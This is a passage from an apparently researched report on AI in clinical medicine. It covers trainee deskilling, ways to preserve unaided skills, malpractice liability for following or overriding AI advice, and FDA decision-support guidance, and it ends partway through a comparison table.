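The final scores were almost identical, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of much more than 5 points in either direction. Average error rose by nearly the same amount in both groups (0.09 and 0.12), and the AI group was already faster before the teaching. The results are therefore weak support for the claim by Alkattan and colleagues that the AI also improved efficiency, which they based on the rise in error being significant only in the conventional group and on the AI group finishing the second test faster.

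The more serious problem is that neither group improved. If an hour of teaching had no measurable effect, there was little learning for the AI to help or hinder. The study is good evidence that one hour with AI marks does no large harm, but we can learn almost nothing from it about years of training with them.

AI seems to teach physical skills better than diagnostic ones. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainees practised robot-assisted suturing of kidney wounds. Those who practised with an expert's path displayed on the screen stayed ahead of the others in three sessions without it, and did better on six measures in the last one. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (2026), a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials of simulation training, found that AI-assisted training worked better than traditional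 teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures but not for assessment and diagnosis.

One reason may be that a trainee following a displayed path still makes every movement herself, and so practises the skill, whereas she doesn't have to spot a polyp herself when the AI has drawn a box around it.

Studies that use AI as a tutor have had mixed results:

- In *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software scored 52 and those taught by an expert scored 54, while those who studied alone scored 38. Each average comes from only a few people.
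- *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes a trial in which AI-based training improved medical students' recognition of hip fractures, and another in which it made no significant difference to their reading of chest X-rays. The students in the hip-fracture trial practised on 100 cases and those in the other on 15.
- In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents who studied with the model did better on an exam soon afterwards than those who used traditional resources. Those who also had teachers to discuss it with did best.
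- In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 students prepared better for group discussions with a custom chatbot, but the gain in what they remembered later was not statistically significant.

These studies show that AI can teach, at least in the short term. But never-skilling concerns trainees who do their daily clinical work with software that has no teaching purpose. The direct test would randomly assign trainees to work with or without such software for months, then examine all of them without it. None of Altal's five trials did this. Altal and colleagues propose such a trial for colonoscopy, measuring trainees' unaided ADR and how well they expose the bowel wall. They note that educators already judge endoscopy simulators by whether the skill carries over to real patients, not by how well trainees do on the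 simulator.

In Hsu's trial, endoscopists who had finished training had an unaided ADR of 52.9% in the first half and 53.7% in the second, although they used software on other patients throughout. This is weak evidence about trainees. Doctors who had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies performed 72% of the unaided procedures, so the average could hide a shortfall among less experienced doctors.

Two experiments outside medicine did include a later test without AI. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of 52 software engineers, those who learned an unfamiliar tool with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned it without one. In a 2025 study of school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who had practised without one. A version designed as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers,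 removed most of the harm. Neither experiment resembles years of supervised work with patients, but the mathematics result supports Monnerat's distinction between AI that delivers answers and AI that asks questions and gives feedback.

### Which skills can safely lapse

New techniques have displaced clinical skills before. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became the usual way to remove a gallbladder have done far fewer open operations than their teachers, and most patients recover faster from the keyhole operation. In *Neverskilling*, Grover considers it certain that learners who grow up with AI will never build some abilities, and thinks the interesting question is which ones.

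Gallbladder surgeons still have to switch to an open operation when a keyhole one goes badly, so they need the older skill in the hardest cases but get little practice at it.

Clinicians can probably let a skill lapse if the software rarely errs or if they have an easier way to catch its errors. A pathologist doesn't need to count thousands of cells by eye if she can check a program's count on a small area. But a radiologist who has to catch cancers the software doesn't mark must be able to search a mammogram herself, because nothing shows her where to look. Software does much of this searching, so trainees may get the least practice at the skill they most need to check the software.

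The same reasoning applies to AI that drafts clinical notes. *From authoring to editing* proposes that medical schools teach students to find errors and omissions in AI-written notes, for example after a simulated consultation. Students may not need to write notes themselves, but they need to know which symptoms belong in a note to notice when one is missing.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. This would protect their practice but put the patients they examine in the meantime at greater risk. Altal estimates that in about one patient in 15, trainees working without detection software would miss an adenoma that they would have found with it, unless a supervisor noticed it.

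## How clinicians' skills can be preserved

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were concerned about deskilling from AI. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software and reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in how hospitals see AI. The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 physicians and 152 nurses over four days in March 2026, according to TechTarget. The question was about deskilling in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of colleagues or trainees rather than themselves.

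The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a larger survey, found that 88% of 1,692 American physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Those with under ten years in practice worried more. Neither survey measured clinicians' skills.

Several remedies are available, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, said there is "no established solution against deskilling right now" (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

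### Scheduled work without AI

A clinic can switch its software off on some days, or for randomly chosen patients, so that clinicians keep practising the whole task. This needs no new equipment, but the patients seen without the software lose whatever benefit it brings.

Skills can fade without such practice. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

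The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. The Polish clinics and the Japanese centre already worked in a similar way, doing about half of their colonoscopies without the software. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If the Polish endoscopists did get worse, doing about half of their colonoscopies unaided was not enough to prevent it.

Clinicians could also work through every case unaided before consulting the AI. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, recommends this in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. The clinician practises on every patient and finds out at once what she missed, and the patient still benefits from the AI. In colonoscopy, the software could show no alerts while she inspects a stretch of bowel and then, before she moves on, mark anything she missed.

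The cost is time, and the practice may be less demanding than truly unaided work, as Du-Crow's eye-tracking experiment suggests.

### Unaided tests and simulation

A hospital could have its clinicians read a set of past cases without AI every few months, then show them their mistakes. This takes each clinician a few hours, and someone has to prepare fresh cases, but it puts no patient at risk. Everyone reads the same cases, so differences between patients cannot distort the results. The thyroid experiment suggests that studying past cases can build unaided skill, since readers' accuracy without AI rose by about 3 points. It does not show how much study clinicians need to keep a skill.

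Tests have a serious weakness because they measure what clinicians can do when they know they are being checked. Radiologists, for example, find more cancers in test sets than in routine screening. A test could therefore detect a lost skill but miss a lapse of attention, and such a lapse may be what happened in Poland.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests designing AI tools that periodically test or coach their users. Such tools would spread the testing through the working day and might make it harder to prepare for.

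Clinicians can also use simulators to practise skills that they cannot practise on recorded cases, such as steering the camera to see behind a fold. *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes staging cases in which the clinician and the AI disagree, to expose and correct both too much and too little trust in the AI. Simulators cost more than recorded cases, and there is little evidence yet on whether they preserve skills in clinicians who use AI.

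### What aviation does

Wachter points to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. The European regulator, EASA (2013), made a similar, non-mandatory recommendation for both simulator training and ordinary flights. Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017) reports that the FAA repeated its advice that year. A later alert, FAA (2022), asked airlines to include its content in their policies, training and proficiency checks.

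The 2013 alert was based on an analysis of flight data that found an increase in manual handling errors. As in the Polish study, other changes over the same period may explain the trend. Another FAA document cites a working group that blamed lack of practice for weaker manual flying, and a NASA study that concluded that cognitive skills such as navigation and recognising failures decline quickly without practice.

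This is reasonable evidence that pilots lose skills they don't practise, but weaker evidence for more hand-flying as a remedy, because an increase in errors does not show that practice would reduce them. If thinking skills fade fastest, pilots may need to practise diagnosing problems as much as handling the controls. The equivalent for an endoscopist would be practice in noticing polyps as well as moving the camera.

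Hand-flying is also safer to practise than diagnosis without AI. The FAA suggested hand-flying when workload is low, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. A pilot who drifts off course can see it on the instruments and has a colleague beside her. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually never finds out, so practising without AI may teach her little unless she gets feedback.

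### Tracking each clinician's results

A clinic could instead compare each endoscopist's unaided ADR over time. This uses records that many clinics already keep, but chance makes it slow.

Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28% of patients and her clinic wants to know whether her rate has fallen to 22%. Even if her skill has not changed, she will find adenomas in 22 or fewer of 100 patients about one time in nine, so a sample of 100 is too small to tell.

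Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. By that standard:

Unaided colonoscopies needed in each period ≈ 7.85 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 815

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks, the terms in brackets account for random variation in the two rates, and 0.06 is the size of the fall. If the clinic already knows the 28% rate precisely from years of records, it needs only about 420 new ones.

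The Polish endoscopists each did about 34 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived. The table shows how long the count would take at that rate and at 40 a year, the rate for an endoscopist who performs 400 colonoscopies a year, one in ten of them unaided.

| What the clinic tracks | New unaided colonoscopies needed | Time at 34 per endoscopist every three months | Time at 40 per endoscopist a year |
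|---|---|---|---|
| One endoscopist, baseline from 815 earlier colonoscopies | 815 | 6 years | 20 years |
| One endoscopist, baseline known precisely | 420 | 3 years | 10 years |
| 19 endoscopists together, baseline from 815 earlier colonoscopies | 815 | 4 months | 13 months |

Individual results varied widely in the Norwegian trial. One of the experienced endoscopists whom Pedersen and colleagues followed found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 36.1% of 216 colonoscopies before using the software and in 28.5% of 260 after the software was removed. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 13. Another's rate nearly doubled, from 14.3% of 91 colonoscopies to 27.7% of 47.

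Tracking also produces false alarms. A clinic that tested 20 endoscopists by this standard would flag a change in about one of them each time, even if nobody had changed. Results may also change because the patients do, as may have happened in Poland.

Tracking a whole clinic is therefore practical, and it could detect a general decline within months. But it could miss a few endoscopists who had got much worse, and recorded cases are probably a better way to find them.

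### Training on known AI errors

Trainers can show clinicians examples of the mistakes their AI system tends to make, such as the kinds of flat polyp it misses. Someone has to collect these examples and replace them when an update changes the system's errors.

This training targets automation bias more than deskilling, but a clinician who knows where the software is weak has a reason to keep searching there herself. The evidence is mixed. Skitka's training reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors, and the Pakistani physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still followed some of ChatGPT's wrong advice.

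Showing people an AI's errors can also make them reject its good advice. The European endoscopy curriculum warns of "algorithm aversion", the tendency to disbelieve an AI after seeing it make a mistake. Training should therefore include cases where the AI was right and the clinician was wrong.

### Limiting AI to those who benefit

If some clinicians gain nothing from the software, they could keep their skills by working without it, and their patients would be no worse off. In the Norwegian trial, the software helped only the inexperienced endoscopists. But the AAMC article describes a Danish study in which experienced endoscopists' detection rates rose by more than 12% with AI, while inexperienced ones did not improve significantly.

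A clinic would struggle to work out for itself which endoscopists benefit from the software. Detecting a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 35% takes about 1,380 colonoscopies with the software and as many without it, more than any single endoscopist could supply. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 per phase in each experience group, so they would reach that number only by combining the two groups.

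If the Norwegian pattern is the right one, this policy would also give AI mainly to clinicians who are still learning. Their patients would benefit, but these clinicians are the most at risk of never acquiring the skill.

### The European endoscopy curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has tried to turn such ideas into a training programme. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out six statements on which specialists voted anonymously. It was published online in December 2025 and in the society's journal in 2026.

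| Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Endoscopists need to understand basic AI concepts | 90% |
| Educational programmes should teach AI literacy, with practice on approved systems | 99% |
| Endoscopists should know about biases such as automation bias and algorithm aversion | 93% |
| Training should teach endoscopists not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions | 97% |
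| Clinics should monitor measures such as the ADR before, during and after introducing AI | 92% |

Each statement needed 80% agreement, and all six passed in the first round. The task force found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally, so the statements are expert opinion, and agreement on them is not evidence that they work.

Mori and colleagues say that a clinic may need to stop using AI software for a period to see how it affects endoscopists' own ability, and could consider withdrawing it if it does harm. They do not say how many colonoscopies this monitoring would take. Lei and colleagues also want clinics to track other measures, including false alarms and lesions that appear between examinations.

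Mori and colleagues also write that no study, in endoscopy or beyond, has tested training in how to interact with AI. That claim seems too strong, given Skitka's experiments with automated aids, but it is a fair description of endoscopy research.

The curriculum leaves open whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics, although its first statement seems to require the basics first. Lei and colleagues cite a cohort study in which endoscopists who trained with detection software had higher long-term detection rates than those who trained conventionally. They also warn that starting too early risks dependency and call for prospective studies.

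### What hospitals and medical schools said they were doing in 2026

Banner Health, an American hospital system, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that other hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

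In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. He once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic techniques would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but he says that better technology later let them handle many of those complications without open surgery. His example supports letting a skill lapse once the technology can deal with its own failures, but hospitals cannot yet assume that diagnostic AI can do this.

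Medical schools described more specific measures to the AAMC. Students at the University of Missouri may have to work out which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are invented. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes has her students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia advises students to think for themselves before consulting AI, learn to criticise its output and reflect on whether it helped them learn.

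These measures are cheap and fit the evidence that people learn less when a tool supplies the answer. The educators presented no data on whether the measures improved their students' reasoning without AI.

### What unaided practice costs patients

If AI improves care, scheduling a session without it may leave some patients worse off so that the clinician can treat later patients better. An invented example shows how the harms and benefits could compare.

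Suppose the software raises an endoscopist's ADR by 5 percentage points, about the gain in the American veterans' study. If she does one colonoscopy in ten without it, she will fail to detect adenomas in about 5 more patients per 1,000 than if she always used it. Suppose also that without those unaided colonoscopies she would lose 6 points of unaided ADR, and that the software would make up for four-fifths of the loss. Her ADR with the software would fall by 1.2 points, so she would detect adenomas in 12 fewer patients per 1,000.

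The unaided sessions are worthwhile if they prevent the whole loss of skill, because she will then miss adenomas in 5 patients per 1,000 instead of 12. If they prevent only half of it, she will miss adenomas in about 13 per 1,000, and the sessions will have done slightly more harm than good. They have to prevent nearly 60% of the loss to break even, and nobody knows if they would.

The loss to patients may be smaller than this for colonoscopy. The American Gastroenterological Association's neutral guideline on detection software describes a "close tradeoff" between benefits and harms, according to *The utility of artificial intelligence in visualization of pediatric gastrointestinal mucosa*. Mori and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in ordinary practice, which found no improvement in detection with the software. Endoscopists who work without it are still giving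 standard care.

Unaided sessions are harder to justify where AI clearly helps. Choosing low-risk patients, much as pilots choose quiet moments to fly by hand, would reduce the harm but also give clinicians less practice. The Polish endoscopists found adenomas less than half as often in patients under 60 as in older ones, so sessions with younger patients would offer far fewer chances to practise finding them. Choosing patients at random would at least spread the risk fairly, and clinics could tell patients about it beforehand.

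Keeping AI away from clinicians to protect their skills also deprives patients of its help. Wachter argues that staying with the status quo because AI seems too frightening is "not a neutral decision", given how poor much care already is. Testing clinicians on recorded cases, or having them read each case before they see the AI's output, mostly avoids this problem because every patient still gets the AI's help.

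## How malpractice liability pushes clinicians to follow or override AI

A clinician who works well without AI may still hesitate to overrule it. If she disagrees with the software and the patient is harmed, her disagreement may be on record, and a lawyer can ask her to justify it.

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused an injury. The duty is rarely in dispute, because treating a patient creates it. A clinician breaches it by falling below the standard of care, the level the law expects of a competent clinician in the same circumstances. A bad outcome is not a breach if the care met that standard.

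American courts have traditionally defined the standard of care as what physicians customarily do, though some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Each side hires medical experts, and a jury decides which to believe. German courts usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the case, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

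### The likely legal position in each combination

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how American law would probably treat a physician who follows or overrides an AI's treatment advice. The answer depends on whether the AI recommended standard care, the treatment physicians customarily give. In this table, the AI is "right" if its advice was best for that patient.

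| | AI recommended standard care | AI recommended something else |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician follows | No injury, so no claim | No injury, so no claim |
| AI right, physician overrides | Injury after nonstandard care: probably liable | Injury after standard care: probably not liable |
| AI wrong, physician follows | Injury after standard care: probably not liable | Injury after nonstandard care: probably liable |
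| AI wrong, physician overrides | No injury, so no claim | No injury, so no claim |

On this analysis, the AI's advice has almost no effect on liability. If the patient is harmed, the physician is at legal risk if she departed from standard care and fairly safe if she followed it, whatever the AI recommended. Her safest policy is to follow the AI when it recommends standard care and override it when it recommends anything else.

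Price and his co-authors therefore considered AI legally safest as a "confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They also recognized that a program that chooses treatments better than physicians do must sometimes disagree with them, so a physician who ignores every disagreement gets little benefit from it. HealthExec quotes their prediction that courts would accept AI advice as a defence for nonstandard care well before holding physicians liable for rejecting it.

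The table fits treatment better than diagnosis. There is no customary answer to whether a scan shows bleeding, so a court has to ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. The patient's lawyer can cite a correct AI flag as evidence that the radiologist should have seen the bleeding, but the flag does not prove it, since the software may detect things that competent radiologists miss.

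### Cases that have reached the courts

Few judges have ruled on any of these situations. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. It found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about one could affect the other.

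The case closest to automation bias is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians followed its output, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed the claim against the physicians to go to trial, on the allegation that they should have checked the program's result or reached the correct one themselves. The ruling did not find them negligent, but it shows that following a program is not a complete defence.

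The same court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licensing agreement gave physicians responsibility for the final decision and partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

Developers have other protections. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software, which is not a physical object. Federal clearance of some medical devices blocks certain claims in state courts. A patient suing a developer usually has to identify a specific design flaw, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the model reached its answer. The clinician may therefore be easier to sue.

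Suing the clinician is also difficult. According to Mello and Guha, the patient must show that the decision to follow or reject the program was unreasonable. A program can work well for most patients and badly for some, so it is hard to prove that the clinician should have known its output was unreliable for that patient. This difficulty protects clinicians who follow a program with a good record.

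### How laypeople judge an unusual dose

Because so few cases exist, researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) based an online experiment on the analysis by Price and colleagues, using a nationally representative sample of American adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient.

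Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analyzed the remaining 1,356. Including everyone gave similar results.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely on medical experts.

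| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Followed advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Overrode nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Overrode standard advice and gave the nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

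(The published mean for German physicians in the second row is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

The physician followed AI advice that turned out to be wrong for the patient in the first two rows, and rejected advice that would have been better in the last two. On average, Americans in 2020 rated following the wrong advice 1.2 points more reasonable than rejecting the right advice. They rated giving the standard dose only 0.7 points more reasonable than giving the nonstandard one.

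Giving standard care against the AI's advice did not fully protect physicians. The 2020 participants rated that decision less reasonable than following an AI recommendation to give five times the standard dose. By the legal analysis, the physician who gave the standard dose should have been the safer of the two. In a real case, if nobody disputed that she had followed the standard of care, a judge could rule for her before it reached a jury.

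Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that their experiment replicates the earlier one, and the four American averages are in the same order. But the advantage of following the AI fell from 1.2 points to 0.4 among Americans. It was 0.5 among German physicians and 0.2 among German adults, who gave more weight to standard care. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, none of the three newer groups rated accepting it significantly differently from rejecting it.

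Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The newer American result does not support that prediction, although the question's wording also changed between the experiments, which could explain some of the difference. Physicians who reject an AI's advice to give standard care and then harm the patient still receive low ratings.

The participants also rated reasonableness without hearing experts, receiving instructions from a judge or discussing the case with other jurors, so their ratings may differ from a jury's verdict. Every version included an injury, so the experiments measure how people assign blame once harm has happened, not how likely harm is. Neither experiment included a physician who worked without AI, so the results cannot show whether using AI raises or lowers a physician's overall risk.

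### How laypeople judge a missed brain bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the earlier chest X-ray experiment on keeping AI results on file. He and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 laypeople to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest. Jurors read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

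| Version of the brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist fared nearly 20 percentage points worse when she missed a bleed that the AI had found than when she used no AI. When the AI missed it too, she fared about 6 points better than with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

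The penalty may partly come from hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it. An AI's mark points out the abnormality and shows that it was visible when the specialist read the image.

Seeing the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient. Bernstein thinks this is because people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it is not. This makes sense when the radiologist and the AI disagree, but it explains less well why blame fell from half to a third when both had missed the bleed. Jurors in that version saw the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. If the rate was low, jurors may have thought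 that the bleed must have been hard to see for the AI to miss it, or that the radiologist had good reason to trust the AI.

A radiologist can use this defence only if someone has measured the AI's error rate, which gives hospitals another reason to test their systems on their own patients.

How much a radiologist is blamed for an error also depends on whether she read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a second experiment by Bernstein's group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged bleeding on a 50-year-old's brain scan but the radiologist saw none. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 106 (75%) thought she had failed in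 her duty, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) told that she had read it first without the result and then again with it.

The 75% is close to the earlier figure for a bleed that the AI had found, and the 53% is close to the 56% for no AI. An unaided first reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although this compares two experiments. In both versions, the radiologist was wrong and the patient suffered the same injury, so participants were rewarding her for the procedure she followed. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

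A clinician's record of her unaided reading could also count against her. If she saw the bleed on her own and then dropped the finding because the AI classified the scan as normal, the file would show that she had abandoned a correct diagnosis. No experiment has tested how jurors would react to that.

### Why defensive practice usually means accepting an alarm

Suppose an AI flags possible bleeds on 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are normal, and she is right about 98 of them. If she overrides every flag, she misses two bleeds, and either patient could sue with the AI's correct result as evidence. If she accepts every flag, 98 patients have unnecessary tests, but few will be injured seriously enough to sue. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives her a reason to accept the flags, even though she would be right to override nearly all of them.

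Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients suffer anxiety and extra tests as a result, and that care becomes more expensive for everyone. British general practitioners surveyed for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* raised the same worry about language models. One expected patients to sue over tests that ChatGPT had suggested and the doctor had not ordered.

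The legal pressure to follow the AI is weaker when it reports nothing. Half of the mock jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreeing with a wrong "all clear" is a poor defence. A radiologist who orders another test despite an "all clear" takes little legal risk. Liability should therefore encourage commission errors more than omission errors, by making false alarms harder to dismiss. Bernstein's X-ray experiment gives some support for this. When radiologists expected the AI's results to be deleted, the only clear improvement was a drop in unneeded scans.

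When AI gives treatment advice, malpractice liability pushes physicians to accept any recommendation of standard care. This is harmless when standard care suits the patient, but it makes physicians less likely to depart from standard care when they have good reason to.

These are inferences from how laypeople assign blame. None of the mock-juror experiments measured whether clinicians who fear lawsuits follow AI more often.

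### Responsibility for the final decision

Rules that make clinicians responsible for the final decision instead give them a reason to check a program's answer and reject it when it looks wrong, because following the program is no excuse. The developer's licence in *Sampson* placed the decision with the physicians, and public rules often do the same. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows clinicians to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians remain accountable for harm when they use AI. The US Food and Drug Administration's test for decision support also assumes that a clinician can review the basis of the advice.

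Illinois went further by prohibiting AI therapy in a law its governor signed in August 2025, according to a state announcement that AJMC (2026) cites.

Clinicians seem to expect the blame in any case. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Others worried about the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's.

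Clinicians feel pressure to agree with AI even when they have final responsibility for the decision. They are answerable for both wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it, and jurors seem to judge wrongly overriding it more harshly. A clinician who suspects a false alarm can order another test before deciding whether to dismiss it. If she suspects that a treatment recommendation is wrong, she may not have that option and may have to choose which decision she would rather defend.

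Courts have not settled how much weight an AI's advice should carry. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the public record, and those that go to trial take years. New technology also takes time to reach the courts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's finding that, in Cook County, Illinois, the first radiology lawsuit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, compared with eight years for CT and four for MRI.

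Contracts and insurance policies can decide who pays for errors involving AI. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals negotiate contracts that make developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. Price and colleagues advise physicians to ask their malpractice insurers whether they cover care that relies on AI in the same way as other care, and whether coverage differs for programs that give little or no reasoning.

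## Whether a reviewing clinician is a reliable safeguard

Contracts and medical boards make clinicians responsible for the final decision, and regulators count on them to catch a program's mistakes. In the United States, some software is exempt from medical-device regulation because a clinician can check its advice. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI will have to design it so that people can oversee it. These rules protect patients only if clinicians reject enough wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones.

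### The American exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. In its current guidance on the exemption, FDA (2026) sets out the law's four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
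- It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or supports such recommendations.
- It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The condition about images and signals keeps programs that mark mammograms, find polyps or read ECGs under FDA regulation, so the exemption mainly applies to written advice. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include programs that warn about drug interactions and allergies.

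The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues comes close to testing the condition about independent review. The students could look up any medicine in a drug reference, but they still followed most of the false alerts. Experienced prescribers might do better, but the experiment shows that people can accept a wrong recommendation even when they have what they need to check it. A developer can meet the legal condition by making review possible, whether or not clinicians do it. The FDA adds only that developers may sometimes need to test the software with users.

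### How the FDA used automation bias, and what changed in 2026

The FDA's September 2022 guidance cited automation bias as a reason to read the exemption narrowly (FDA, 2022). The agency argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than one item from a list, and that those making urgent decisions have too little time to consider other information. It therefore held that software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or that supported urgent decisions, directed clinicians' judgement instead of supporting it and could not be exempt. The FDA also treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific answer. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes this reading as significantly narrower than the agency's 2019 draft.

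According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics who objected that the law did not support the new restrictions included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. The objection has some merit, because the law's four conditions do not mention single answers or urgency. However, a decision that leaves no time for review is hard to reconcile with the condition about independent review.

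The FDA's evidence is also weak. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA supports its concern with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Goddard's pooled analysis would have better supported the general claim that wrong software output misleads clinicians. There is less evidence for the FDA's two specific arguments. The trainees in the Czech ECG experiment did better with four proposed diagnoses than with one wrong one, but the correct diagnosis was always among the four. Pathologists with a ten-second limit gave a program's estimate more weight, but they did not show automation bias more often.

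The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026), issuing one version on 6 January and replacing it with another dated 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA did not ask for public comment before the 6 January revision, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

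| | 2022 guidance | Guidance of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
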